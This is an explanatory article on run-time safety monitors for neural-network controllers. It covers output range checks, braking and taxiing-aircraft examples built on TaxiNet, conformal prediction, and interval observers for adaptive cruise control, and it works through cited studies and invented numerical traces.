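# Run-time safety monitors for neural networks in control systems: range checks on frozen networks and monitors for adaptive ones

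## What a run-time monitor does and what freezing a network changes

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks one component of a control system while the system operates, and can limit the component's output or disconnect it. Engineers put such monitors around neural networks in aircraft, cars and robots. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Because nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, engineers cannot trace each part of it back to a requirement, as they do with ordinary control software. A monitor reduces how much they have to prove about the network, because they can instead prove something about the monitor, which is much smaller.

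How much that helps depends on whether the network's weights change in service. A frozen network keeps the weights it had when it entered service. An adaptive network keeps adjusting its weights in response to measured errors, which makes it attractive for machines that may be damaged. NASA flew both kinds on the same F-15 research aircraft, and they needed quite different monitors.

### The control loop

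The loop has five parts. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The network turns the measurements into an estimate of the vehicle's position, a correction to a command, or the whole command. The controller, which in the simplest designs is the network itself, sends the command to an actuator, such as a brake or the motor that moves a rudder. The actuator acts on the machine, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats, usually many times a second.

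In the simplest arrangement, the monitor sits just before the actuator. The network, or other primary controller, produces a desired input u_des. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the monitor as a mapping from u_des and the measured state x to u_act, the input the machine receives. The monitor is designed first to keep the state within the safety constraints, and then to keep u_act as close to u_des as those constraints allow, so a good monitor changes nothing most of the time. When it intervenes, it can alter the command, or it can disengage the network and pass control to a conventional fallback controller that engineers have verified separately.

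This scheme also works when the primary controller is not a neural network, and even when it is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system needed the aircraft's state and a recovery manoeuvre, but no model of the pilot. The main attraction for neural networks is that the monitor likewise doesn't depend on what happens inside the primary controller, so verifying the monitor gets no harder as the network grows. Hobbs and colleagues warn that using a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

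### Faults, delays and false alarms

A fault here is a defect or damage in the network, its inputs or the controlled machine that can lead to dangerous behaviour. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard taxonomy, distinguishes faults from errors and failures. Roughly, the fault is the cause, the error is the wrong internal value it produces, and the failure is the wrong behaviour seen from outside the system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies three categories of fault from this taxonomy to learned components. Development faults enter during design and training, physical faults arise in the hardware, and interaction faults come from using the system in conditions it was not designed for.

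HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, defines a fault as active when it produces an error and dormant until then. For monitoring, a more useful category is the latent fault, which is present but has not yet changed any signal the monitor watches. Unlike a dormant fault, a latent fault may already be doing harm elsewhere in the control loop.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the monitor's response. A false alarm is an intervention when nothing dangerous is happening. A monitor that waits for more evidence gives fewer false alarms but responds later, so designers trade one against the other. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) treats this as a fundamental difficulty of run-time monitoring, and adds that a fail-safe mechanism may not react soon enough if the system is already near the edge of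 its safe region.

### The range check

The simplest monitor compares the network's output u with a lower limit a and an upper limit b, both fixed before service:

- if a ≤ u ≤ b, pass u unchanged;
- otherwise, either clamp (send the nearer limit, which is max(a, min(b, u))) or disengage the network.

Clamping leaves a possibly faulty network in the control loop but limits its influence. Disengagement removes the network, so safety then depends on the fallback controller and a clean handover. The designer must also decide whether and when the network may resume control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay with the backup until some release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe again and may therefore switch back and forth between the network and the backup.

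"The network has a monitor" can mean that the output stays in range, that the monitor detects a fault, that it detects the fault in time, or that the machine stays safe. A range check with a clamp guarantees only the first, but it does so for any network, whether trained well or badly, frozen or adaptive.

### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and an obstacle stands 40 m ahead. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a constant deceleration of v²/2d, here 400/80 = 5 m/s². A neural network commands the brakes, and a range check allows commands from 0 to 8 m/s². The upper limit is about the most that tyres can hold on a dry road. A fault makes the network output 2 m/s².

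The check passes the value 2, which is a good braking command in other situations. After t seconds the speed is 20 − 2t and the remaining distance is 40 − 20t + t². Full braking at 8 m/s² can still stop the car as long as (20 − 2t)² ≤ 16(40 − 20t + t²), and the two sides become equal at t = 10 − √80, just over 1.05 s. The car is then 20 m from the obstacle and moving at 17.9 m/s. If the output stays at 2, the car hits the obstacle about 1.2 s later, at 15.5 m/s.

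For those 1.2 s the car has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is in an allowed state because it has not touched the wall, but not in a safe one. A monitor that checks states as well as outputs can use this distinction. It could compute the required deceleration, v²/2d, find that 5 is needed, and flag the 2 at once. (Later designs build on the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe.) Such a monitor needs trustworthy measurements of its own, and it must act quickly. If it waits a second to rule out a glitch, the brakes have only about a twentieth of a second to build up pressure.

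Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, measured the gaps between detection, timely detection and safety. They simulated a small car in 2,000 scenes of crossing traffic. The car's controller was an optimiser, not a neural network, but the timing problem is the same. For every collision, they calculated the last moment at which braking alone could have prevented contact, and they counted an alarm as usable only if it came at least 0.1 s earlier. A usable alarm was possible in 309 collisions. They tested two alarm systems, one based on how strongly the need to avoid each vehicle constrained the optimiser, and the other a set of fifteen detectors based on distance and closing speed. In 78 of the 309 collisions, neither system gave a usable warning. All 78 still produced an alarm, at a median of only 0.05 s past the deadline, so a report that counted detections would score them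 as successes.

The researchers also re-ran the 85 collisions in which only the optimiser-based alarm had come in time, with full braking from the alarm onwards, and the car avoided 82 of them. The experiment lacked a control with the same braking at moments without an alarm, so the result is better evidence that braking worked than that the alarm was well timed. When every measurement arrived 0.1 s late, the number of collisions with a usable braking window rose from 309 to 969.

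The deadline also depends on what the fallback can do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied neural networks that steer a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They saved the state of the simulation at regular steps, then restarted it many times from each saved state to estimate the chance of success. Of 66 failed attempts by one network, only 14 contained a moment when carrying on had an estimated chance of at least one half. When a short scripted recovery manoeuvre was also available, 34 of the same 66 attempts contained such a moment, so a warning could achieve more.

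### The same car with weak brakes

Now suppose the network works properly but the brakes deliver only half the deceleration it commands. The car still needs 5 m/s², so the correct command is 10 m/s², which the range check rejects.

| Brakes | Network's command | Range check | Actual deceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | passes | 5 | stops at the obstacle |
| Sound | 2 | passes | 2 | hits at 15.5 m/s |
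| Half strength | 5 | passes | 2.5 | hits at 14.1 m/s |
| Half strength | 10 | clamps to 8 | 4 | hits at 8.9 m/s |
| Half strength | 10 | switched off | 5 | stops at the obstacle |

The limit of 8 was correct for the deceleration the tyres can provide, but the check applies it to the command, which equalled the deceleration only while the brakes worked. Raising the limit to 16 would let the right command through, but it would also let a faulty network in an undamaged car command twice the deceleration the tyres can provide.

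The brake fault may have been latent for a long time, because the command was 0 while the car cruised and halving it had no effect. The range check is also slow to respond once braking starts. If a frozen network always commands v²/2d, its first command is 5. The car slows too little, so the command gradually rises, reaching 8 after about 1.35 s, when the car is 15.6 m from the obstacle and doing 15.8 m/s. The range check first acts at that point, and it holds the command down.

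The monitor that compares speed and distance also fails here if it still assumes that full braking means 8 m/s². It calculates that a car at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so 40 m is more than enough. With commands capped at 8 m/s² and brakes at half strength, the car actually needs 50 m and should have started braking half a second earlier. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that guarantees derived from a model are no longer valid when the real system departs far enough from it.

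The clamp at 8 is a false alarm by any sensible standard, since it blocks the one command that would have stopped the car. Formally it is not, because the command was outside the permitted range. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) deals with functions whose value must stay within bounds, and fall on average, for a system to count as safe. Its monitor for the bounds raises an alarm only when the value lies outside the interval [l, u]. This monitor is trivial to build and has a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, but that rate counts only alarms raised while the value is inside the interval. It does not show whether leaving the interval is dangerous, which can change when the machine changes.

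False alarms matter even when they do no direct harm. In the robot study, an alarm stopped the attempt and started a new one, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a monitor could raise before the needless restarts wasted more time than it saved. For a network that failed in about 14 per cent of attempts, the limit was roughly 3 per cent of successful attempts, assuming an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. For a real monitor, which counted the steps since the arm had last moved appreciably, the limit was 1 per cent, but it raised false alarms on 7.25 per cent. These figures should not be applied directly to vehicles, because every failure in the study was a timeout, which wastes time but breaks nothing. Where a missed failure means a crash, many more false alarms are acceptable, provided that the fallback is itself safe.

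### Where the limits come from

Some limits come from physics, such as the grip of a tyre, and others from structure, such as how many times the aircraft's weight a wing can bear. In aviation, a large share comes from test envelopes, the regions of flight that test pilots and engineers have explored. Antonakis and Kraïem write in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) that engineers usually analyse experimental or test data, then set boundaries by hand for quantities such as airspeed, load factor and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air, which causes a stall if too large). The engineers then tune the limiters that enforce these boundaries. Antonakis and Kraïem call the process laborious and expensive, especially for unconventional aircraft.

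Limits can also come from training data. To correct hardware faults that flip a bit during a calculation, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, ran frozen networks on their training data, recorded how large the values inside the network became, and clamped later values to those bounds. In one driving example, a fault changed the steering output from 156.58° to −46.47°; with clamping, the output was 156.91°. Across the two driving networks tested, clamping reduced the share of injected faults that corrupted the output from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent. Without a fault, values rarely hit the bounds; in one image classifier, they did so in 5 of 50,000 cases.

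An output of −46° is an ordinary steering angle, so a range check on the output alone would probably have passed it. The clamps worked because they were inside the network, where a flipped bit tends to produce a very large number. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one flipped bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in a common 16-bit number format. Its method corrects errors that move a value into a different range and ignores errors within a range, because networks tolerate small disturbances. This is reasonable for random bit flips deep inside a large network, but not for the final braking command, where 2 and 5 lie in the same range and an error that changed one to the other would go uncorrected.

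Limits derived from training data lose their basis when the network's weights change, because they describe the network. Structural limits describe the machine, so they remain valid however much the network is retrained, but damage to the machine can make them wrong.

### What freezing changes

A frozen network gives the same output for the same input throughout its service, provided that any internal memory counts as part of the input. Engineers can therefore work out before service which outputs the network can produce over a region of inputs, and rely on the answer for as long as the weights and the region stay the same. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation and can go through safety assurance beforehand, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, so that "it is not possible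 to qualify each version".

Even a frozen network, which needs to be certified only once, can be hard to certify. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on a three-year project, says it is still uncertain how to certify such components with confidence. Antonakis and Kraïem note that a network's output rapidly departs from the truth outside its training domain. Dario and colleagues stress that a network can also fail on inputs that resemble its training data, so they want separate monitors for the operating conditions, for how closely each input resembles the training data, and for signs in the network's internal values or outputs that this particular model is about to err.

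An adaptive network's weights depend on all the data it has received since learning began, so engineers can tell little about the weights an hour later by analysing the starting weights. Instead, they have to analyse the learning rule and all the weights it could produce. They attempt this with stability proofs for adaptive controllers.

The braking car shows the difficulty even when the network has a single weight w and its command is w·v²/2d, where v²/2d is the required deceleration. If w is frozen at 1, a one-line proof shows that the command stays between 0 and 8 whenever the required deceleration does. An adaptive network instead raises w while the measured deceleration is below v²/2d and stops when the two are equal. If the brakes are at half strength, w settles at 2 and the command for the car in the example becomes 10, which is correct. If the brakes are sound but a faulty sensor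 reports half the true deceleration, w again rises to 2 and the command is again 10, which is now more than the tyres can hold. Because the weight and the output are the same in both cases, no limit on either can allow the command that saves the car and block the one that makes it skid.

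## Output limits on a frozen camera network that steers a taxiing aircraft

With a frozen network, engineers can fit the monitor's limits to test results. Several research groups have tried this on the same task, in which a deep neural network keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. Boeing developed the original network, which most papers call TaxiNet, for a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It has only two outputs, so limits on them are simple to write. These limits catch gross errors, but an estimate can be wrong by half the width of a runway and still satisfy all of them.

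### How the aircraft steers

A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. The network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error, which is its distance from the centreline (positive to the right), and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline (positive when the nose points right). It processes each image separately, so nothing in the network stops the estimates from jumping from one image to the next.

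A conventional controller with fixed gains steers by these two numbers. In the version that Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, tested on a simulated Cessna rolling at 5 m/s, the controller computes

−0.74 × (distance from centreline) − 0.44 × (heading error)

and turns left when the result is negative. An aircraft 2 m to the right of the line and pointing straight ahead gets −1.48, so it turns left, towards the line. If the network wrongly puts the aircraft 2 m to the left, the result is +1.48 and the controller steers it further off.

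Most of the tests used X-Plane, a flight simulator that supplies both the camera images and the aircraft's true position. A monitor on a real aircraft would not have the true position.

### Choosing the limits

The most detailed rules for this task come from He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*. Their monitor uses R2U2, a program developed with NASA that reads a system's signals and checks them against rules about what must hold, and for how long. To choose the numbers in the rules, they used a second program, SYSAI, which picks a starting position and heading, runs the simulation, and adds the result to a statistical model. It then concentrates its runs near the boundary between success and failure, where they add the most information.

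A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a threshold distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a threshold of 30 ft, about half did with 40 ft, and all did with 50 ft. Runs that started to the left of the centreline went better than those that started to the right. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found a similar asymmetry and attributed it to the camera's position on the right wing, which gives it a better view of the line from the left.

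For each starting position and heading, He and colleagues then mapped the largest distance from the centreline that the aircraft would reach. The starts for which this distance stayed below 40 ft form the safety envelope, and the monitor can check whether a run begins inside it. The threshold has to be chosen to suit the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues count the aircraft as off their simulated runway at 10 m from the centreline, so on that runway an aircraft could leave the pavement and still be within the 40 ft (12.2 m) limit.

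The envelope also depends on the light. All those runs took place at 9 am in clear weather. When He and colleagues varied the time of day and kept the 40 ft threshold, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Images from earlier in the morning were darker than those in the training data, and by 3 pm the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), a later paper by He and Schumann from the same team, limits operation to between 9 am and 2.30 pm. This rule depends only on the time, so it works even when the network's estimates are wrong.

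### Rules that extend over time

A plain range check responds to a single bad reading, which the aircraft would hardly notice at taxiing speed. R2U2's rules can require the problem to last. For heading, He and colleagues allow estimates between −10° and 10° and tolerate shorter excursions than 2 seconds. In simplified notation, the monitor raises an alarm when

H[2 s] (heading error < −10° or heading error > 10°)

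where H[2 s] means "at every reading in the last 2 seconds". Another rule can limit the excursions themselves, for instance to three in 20 seconds.

He and Schumann also limit how fast the estimates may change, because they "should not 'jump around'". Their table doesn't specify the limit, but geometry gives a rough one. An aircraft moving at speed v with heading error h drifts sideways at v × sin h, which at 5 m/s and 10° is 0.87 m/s. If the estimated distance changes by much more than that in a second, either the estimate is wrong or the aircraft is pointing well away from the centreline. The opposite rule flags the case where neither estimate changes at all for some time, which probably means something has stuck.

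Rules can also combine signals. One forbids the aircraft from being near the right edge and pointing right for more than 10 seconds, and a mirror-image rule covers the left edge. Other rules detect oscillation with a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into frequencies, or check the front wheel's speed and the image's brightness. The monitor reads its signals once a second. He and Schumann allow brief violations of nearly every rule to avoid too many false alarms.

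The monitor for dirt on the lens does much more than a range check. He and colleagues simulated a dark spot in different parts of the image and found that many positions did no harm, but spots near the horizon or close to the front wheel could make the steering fail. Their monitor therefore locates the spot with conventional software, looks up the risk for that part of the image, and raises an alarm only if the risk is high and persists. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would often disconnect a network that was working well.

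An alarm operates a switch that disconnects the network. The proposed fallbacks are dead reckoning (working out the position from speed and direction), stopping, or calling a remote operator. He and Schumann add an intermediate step, in which the monitor switches to a second frozen network before resorting to a fallback. The first network performs better overall, but the second is less sensitive to dirt, so a spot in a critical place triggers a change from the first to the second. An example rule in the 2023 conference version of their paper allows the change only after the image has been blurred for 10 seconds and if the second network has been inactive for at least 20 seconds, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. However, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s covers 50 m during the 10-second wait.

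Some of the switching rules use the estimated distance from the centreline. The first network has a small bias when the aircraft is left of the centreline, and the second makes large errors when it is far to the right, so the monitor gives priority to the second network on the left and the first on the right. If a network's estimate places the aircraft on the wrong side, the monitor can therefore select the wrong network.

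In what they call initial results, He and colleagues measured how often the steering succeeded, but not how often the monitor detected a failure or raised a false alarm.

### A wrong estimate that passes

The trace below is invented. The aircraft is to the right of the centreline and slowly returning to it. At second 3, the network starts to measure its distance from a painted stripe 10 m to the right of the centreline. The monitor has three rules, each of which tolerates violations until they have lasted 2 seconds, which means three readings in a row:

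- the estimated distance must be between −8 and 8 m;
- the estimated heading error must be between −10° and 10°;
- the estimated distance must not change by more than 1 m in a second.

| Second | True distance (m) | Estimated distance (m) | Estimated heading error | Rule broken | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2° | none | no |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −14° | heading | no |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −2° | none | no |
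| 3 | 2.5 | −7.5 | −2° | rate of change | no |
| 4 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 3° | none | no |
| 5 | 3.0 | −7.0 | 7° | none | no |
| 6 | 3.7 | −6.3 | 9° | none | no |
| 7 | 4.4 | −5.6 | 9° | none | no |

At second 1 the tolerance correctly ignores a glitch. If the heading estimate had stayed at −14°, the alarm would have come at second 3. But at second 3 the same tolerance lets through a jump of 10.2 m, which is physically impossible for this aircraft. A jump to a wrong but steady value breaks the rate rule only once, so it never triggers an alarm that requires three violations in a row.

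From second 4 onwards, the estimates look like a good recovery, in which the aircraft is on the left of the runway, pointing right and closing in on the centreline. The aircraft is actually on the right and heading for the edge. The rule against being near the right edge and pointing right doesn't catch this, because the monitor uses the same wrong estimate to calculate which side the aircraft is on.

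Removing the tolerance from the rate rule would catch this jump, but would also raise an alarm for every one-reading glitch in the distance. It would not help if the aircraft entered the runway with the stripe already in view, because then there would be no jump. Tighter limits don't solve the problem either. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses limits of ±8 m for distance, as in the trace, and ±35° for heading, and treats any aircraft outside them as having failed. These limits define safety for the aircraft's true position, but checking the network's output against them tests only whether the network places the aircraft on the runway. A network that always output "0 m, 0°" would satisfy any such limits, and only the rule about stuck outputs would catch it.

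Chakraborty and colleagues found a real case much like the invented one, in which the network, in simulated morning light, followed a marking along the side of the runway and steered the aircraft off. From the same starting point at night, the aircraft taxied safely because the marking was too dim to mislead the network. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, found further errors near the markers 1,000 ft along the runway, where black skid marks covered the white centreline. They suggest that a monitor for this network might work better if it used information such as the weather and the time of day instead of the camera images and the network's output.

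A monitor can instead compare the outputs of several networks. Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and raised an alarm when their estimates disagreed. The alarm missed some states in which all five agreed on a wrong answer, and it went off in others where the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. Agreement was weak evidence that the networks were right because all five had the same task and the same kind of input.

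### Checking against other sensors

The direct solution is to measure the aircraft's position some other way. The rules that He and Schumann list do this only at startup, when the network's estimates must be close to the starting position from the navigation system. That check would catch the error if the aircraft started with the wrong line in view, but not if it reached a misleading stripe halfway down the runway.

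Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a monitor that keeps checking. A team at the aerospace company Collins built it for Boeing's taxiing system, with three separate estimates of the distance from the centreline:

- The preferred estimate adds up velocity measurements from GPS.
- A conventional computer-vision program looks for the centreline by its edges and pattern. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and its estimates also correct the GPS position.
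- An inertial system adds up measured accelerations, and serves when the other two are unavailable.

The monitor uses the estimate with the highest confidence. It then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down, or halt, depending on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. The network's estimate can be wrong as long as the aircraft stays far enough from the edge. In the invented trace, such a monitor would use a distance near the true 4.4 m at second 7, and would slow or stop the aircraft as it approached the edge.

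To test the monitors, the Collins team deliberately trained bad networks. They trained one only on morning images and tested it in taxiing at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both demonstrations the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can work against chosen defects. The demonstrations did not include a count of interventions over many ordinary runs, so they don't show how often the monitor would stop an aircraft needlessly.

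Needless stops are a problem because a stationary aircraft blocks the runway. The slow command is partly meant to prevent them, by shortening the stopping distance and giving both the network and the monitor's own estimate time to improve. Another monitor compares the camera image with the training data, and the system uses the result when deciding whether to recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

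The independent estimates also have errors. Suppose the GPS velocity has a constant sideways error of 0.05 m/s (an invented figure). Over a three-minute run, the estimated position drifts by 9 m, almost the whole distance to the edge in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation. The vision program can correct the drift, but it searches camera images for painted lines, so a side stripe might mislead it as well. If the monitor allows a wide margin for these errors, it slows or stops the aircraft while it is still safely on the runway, but with a narrow margin, the aircraft may leave the runway while its estimated position is still inside the edge.

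### Learning which images lead to failure

A monitor can learn the conditions in which the network tends to fail instead of measuring the position again. Torfah and colleagues simulated 500 runs with different weather, times of day and starting positions. They trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests, to predict whether the aircraft would soon stray more than 2.5 m from the centreline. The first tree used only the weather, time and starting position, and raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft cast a shadow. Many runs still failed at the skid marks. A second tree also used information about skid marks over the last 10 time steps. When it raised an alarm, a stand-in for a human driver steered the aircraft back to the centre before the network resumed control. In service, the skid-mark information would have to come from a map or another detector. The researchers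 weighted the training so that the tree missed fewer runway departures but raised more false alarms, and they give no figure for either.

For each position and heading in 12 combinations of airport, lighting and cloud, Gupta and colleagues calculated whether the network would steer the aircraft off the runway within 8 seconds. They labelled 240,000 images accordingly and trained a second neural network to recognise the dangerous ones. Labelling by outcome mattered because some large errors in the first network's estimates did no harm, while some small ones led the aircraft off the runway.

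In tests at a new time of day on the three training airports, and on two new airports, this detector recognised between 90.3 and 97.4 per cent of the dangerous images. At San Francisco, in one of the two weather conditions, it recognised 90.3 per cent of the dangerous images but classified only 89.7 per cent of all images correctly, so it must have flagged more than one safe image in ten. Most of the mistakes lay near the boundary between safe and dangerous states, so an aircraft close to the centreline would probably cause fewer false alarms. The detector also missed failures caused by yellow lines, which did not appear on any of the training runways.

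The aircraft can still leave the runway after the detector flags an image, because each flag reduced its speed by only 0.01 m/s. The system processed 25 images a second, down from 33 without the detector, so an aircraft moving at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop even if every image is flagged. In one test case, the share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent, which left about seven in ten of the original failures. Braking harder at each flag would presumably prevent more failures, but would also make each false alarm more disruptive.

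Chakraborty and colleagues added a statistical guarantee on missed failures to this detector. They set aside images known to lead to failure, recorded the detector's score for each, and set the alarm threshold low enough to include a chosen share of them, for example 95 per cent. If new failure images come from the same distribution, the detector flags each with at least that probability. This technique, called conformal prediction, requires no assumptions about how the detector works. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, since a detector that flagged every image would also meet it. It also doesn't cover images with a new kind of runway marking, because they come from a different distribution.

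### Steering with a margin for error

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to replace the network's single answer with a set of possible positions. The researchers used a different network and a small simulated robot on a taxiway, with 5,500 images in all. The network sorts each image into one of 15 combinations of distance and heading. The monitor permits a steering command (left, right or straight) only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. A set that includes both edges may leave no permitted command, because steering away from one edge means steering towards the other. The researchers call this state "stuck" and end the run there, without choosing a fallback.

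Scarbro and colleagues tested sets designed to contain the true position with a probability of 95, 99 or 99.5 per cent. Higher probabilities meant larger sets, and the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. At 95 per cent, it completed more runs than a robot whose monitor trusted the network's single estimate. At the two higher settings it often completed fewer, because it was very likely to get stuck. The monitor improves safety by refusing to continue, so a false alarm can stop a run unnecessarily. These probabilities apply to images like those used for calibration. Once the monitor influences the steering, the robot visits different positions and collects different images, and Scarbro and colleagues leave a full safety guarantee under those conditions to future work.

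*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) also uses TaxiNet and X-Plane, but its filter corrects the steering instead of stopping the aircraft. The filter is designed for an attacker who slightly alters the camera image. Given a limit on how much each pixel can change, it calculates the range of estimates the network could have produced from the unaltered image. It then widens this range by the network's known maximum error and checks whether the proposed steering is safe for every position in the widened range. If it isn't, the filter replaces it with the command that has the best worst-case outcome. In the paper's example, the attack drove the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on the runway with it. Each step took about 0.032 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds between steering commands.

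This filter can correct an estimate that is wrong but plausible, which an ordinary range check cannot do. Its guarantee holds only if the assumed maximum error is correct, and Rober and colleagues assume that engineers can establish that maximum by calibration after training. If the limit is 1 m and a side stripe causes an error of 10 m in an unaltered image, the true position lies outside the range that the filter considers. Raising the limit to 10 m would include the true position, but on a runway that extends 10 m either side of the centreline, the filter would have to treat an aircraft in the middle as if it might be at either edge.

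## Computed state bounds for a frozen network in cruise control

The taxiing filter of Rober and colleagues calculates which outputs its network could have produced. A monitor can rely entirely on such calculations, deriving its limits from the network's weights and a model of the machine instead of from test results. Such a monitor is usually an interval observer, a program that runs alongside the machine and keeps a lower and an upper bound on each part of the machine's true state, including parts that no sensor measures.

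Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, designed an interval observer for systems that contain a neural network. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, also accounted for disturbances and sensor noise. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, tightened the state bounds. All three tested their designs on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a frozen network sets a car's acceleration. The car should hold the driver's chosen speed but keep a safe distance from the car in front.

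### Bounds on one neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the first input lies between 1 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Because the second weight is negative, the sum is smallest when the second input is largest:

- smallest sum: 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1
- largest sum: 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4

Xiang computes the bounds by applying interval arithmetic layer by layer. He separates the positive and negative weights and uses them to build two auxiliary networks, a lower and an upper one. The lower network multiplies positive weights by the lower bounds of the inputs and negative weights by the upper bounds, and the upper network does the reverse. Common activation functions never decrease as their input increases, so they keep the bounds in order. For any input in the given range, the original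 network's output therefore lies between the outputs of the two auxiliary networks.

The calculation takes only slightly longer than running the network a few times. Exact verification can be far slower. Xiang notes that some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network took more than 100 hours to verify.

The bounds are valid only for the weights that produced them. If an update changes the weights to (3, −1), the sum lies between 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 6. A monitor that still used the old range of 1 to 4 would flag the correct sum of 6, produced by inputs of 2 and 0, as a fault. It would also accept a sum of 1.5, which the updated neuron cannot produce.

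### From the network's command to the car's state

The observer turns a range of commands into a range of speeds by running a model of the car twice, once for each bound. As an invented example, suppose the speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, the network's command is between −1 and 0 m/s², and each step lasts 0.1 s. Using the model alone, the observer calculates that the next speed is between 18.9 and 21 m/s. The width of the range has grown from 2 to 2.1 m/s and keeps growing at every step, so the bounds remain true but soon become too wide to be useful.

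Measurements stop this growth. If a speedometer accurate to 0.2 m/s reads 20.1, the speed is between 19.9 and 20.3. The observer mixes this range with the old bounds, in proportions set by a number L called the gain:

new upper bound = (1 − L) × old upper bound + L × (reading + 0.2) + 0.1 × largest command

new lower bound = (1 − L) × old lower bound + L × (reading − 0.2) + 0.1 × smallest command

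With L = 0.5, the new bounds are 19.35 and 20.65, and after more steps their width settles at 0.6. With L = 1, the observer discards its old bounds and computes new ones from each reading. A gain above 1 can make the bounds invalid, because 1 − L is then negative and a higher old upper bound produces a lower new one. With L = 1.5, the computed upper bound is 19.95, which is below the computed lower bound of 20.25.

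A real car has several state variables that affect each other, so L becomes a matrix, which is hard to choose by hand. Xiang finds separate gains for the lower and upper bounds by linear programming, a method for optimising under linear inequalities. Some of the inequalities keep the true state between the bounds. Others make the distance between the bounds and the true state eventually fall below a fixed size, called an ultimate bound, and stay there. Without this second group, the bounds could enclose the state but grow infinitely wide.

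### Xiang's simulation

Xiang's controller is a small network with 20 neurons in its hidden layer. Its inputs are the driver's chosen speed and time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car, and the relative speed. The monitor has no access to the lead car's acceleration command, only to its range, −3 to 2 m/s². Throughout a 100-second simulation, the bounds enclosed the true positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars.

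The monitor receives the same measurements as the network, so it can compute the network's response to them exactly. The gains therefore don't depend on the network, and Xiang points out that the method suits networks of any size.

The test was easy, however, because the sensors measured the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed without error, and no unmodelled disturbance acted on either car. The observer therefore added information only about quantities such as the accelerations, and not about the distance, which matters most for avoiding a collision.

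### Sensor noise and the forecast one step ahead

Lan allows for disturbances and sensor errors that stay within limits known in advance. His observer uses a single gain matrix and works in steps of 0.05 s. An optimisation chooses the gain so that disturbances and noise widen the bounds as little as possible. His bounds were tighter than Xiang's on a small numerical example adapted from Xiang's paper, with disturbance and noise added.

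For cruise control, Lan reused Xiang's network. The cars start 40 m apart at 20 m/s, and the driver's chosen speed is 30 m/s. Sensors measure the position, speed and acceleration of both cars with errors of at most 0.001, or one millimetre for position. The bounds enclosed all six quantities for the whole 300 seconds, but real sensors are much less accurate.

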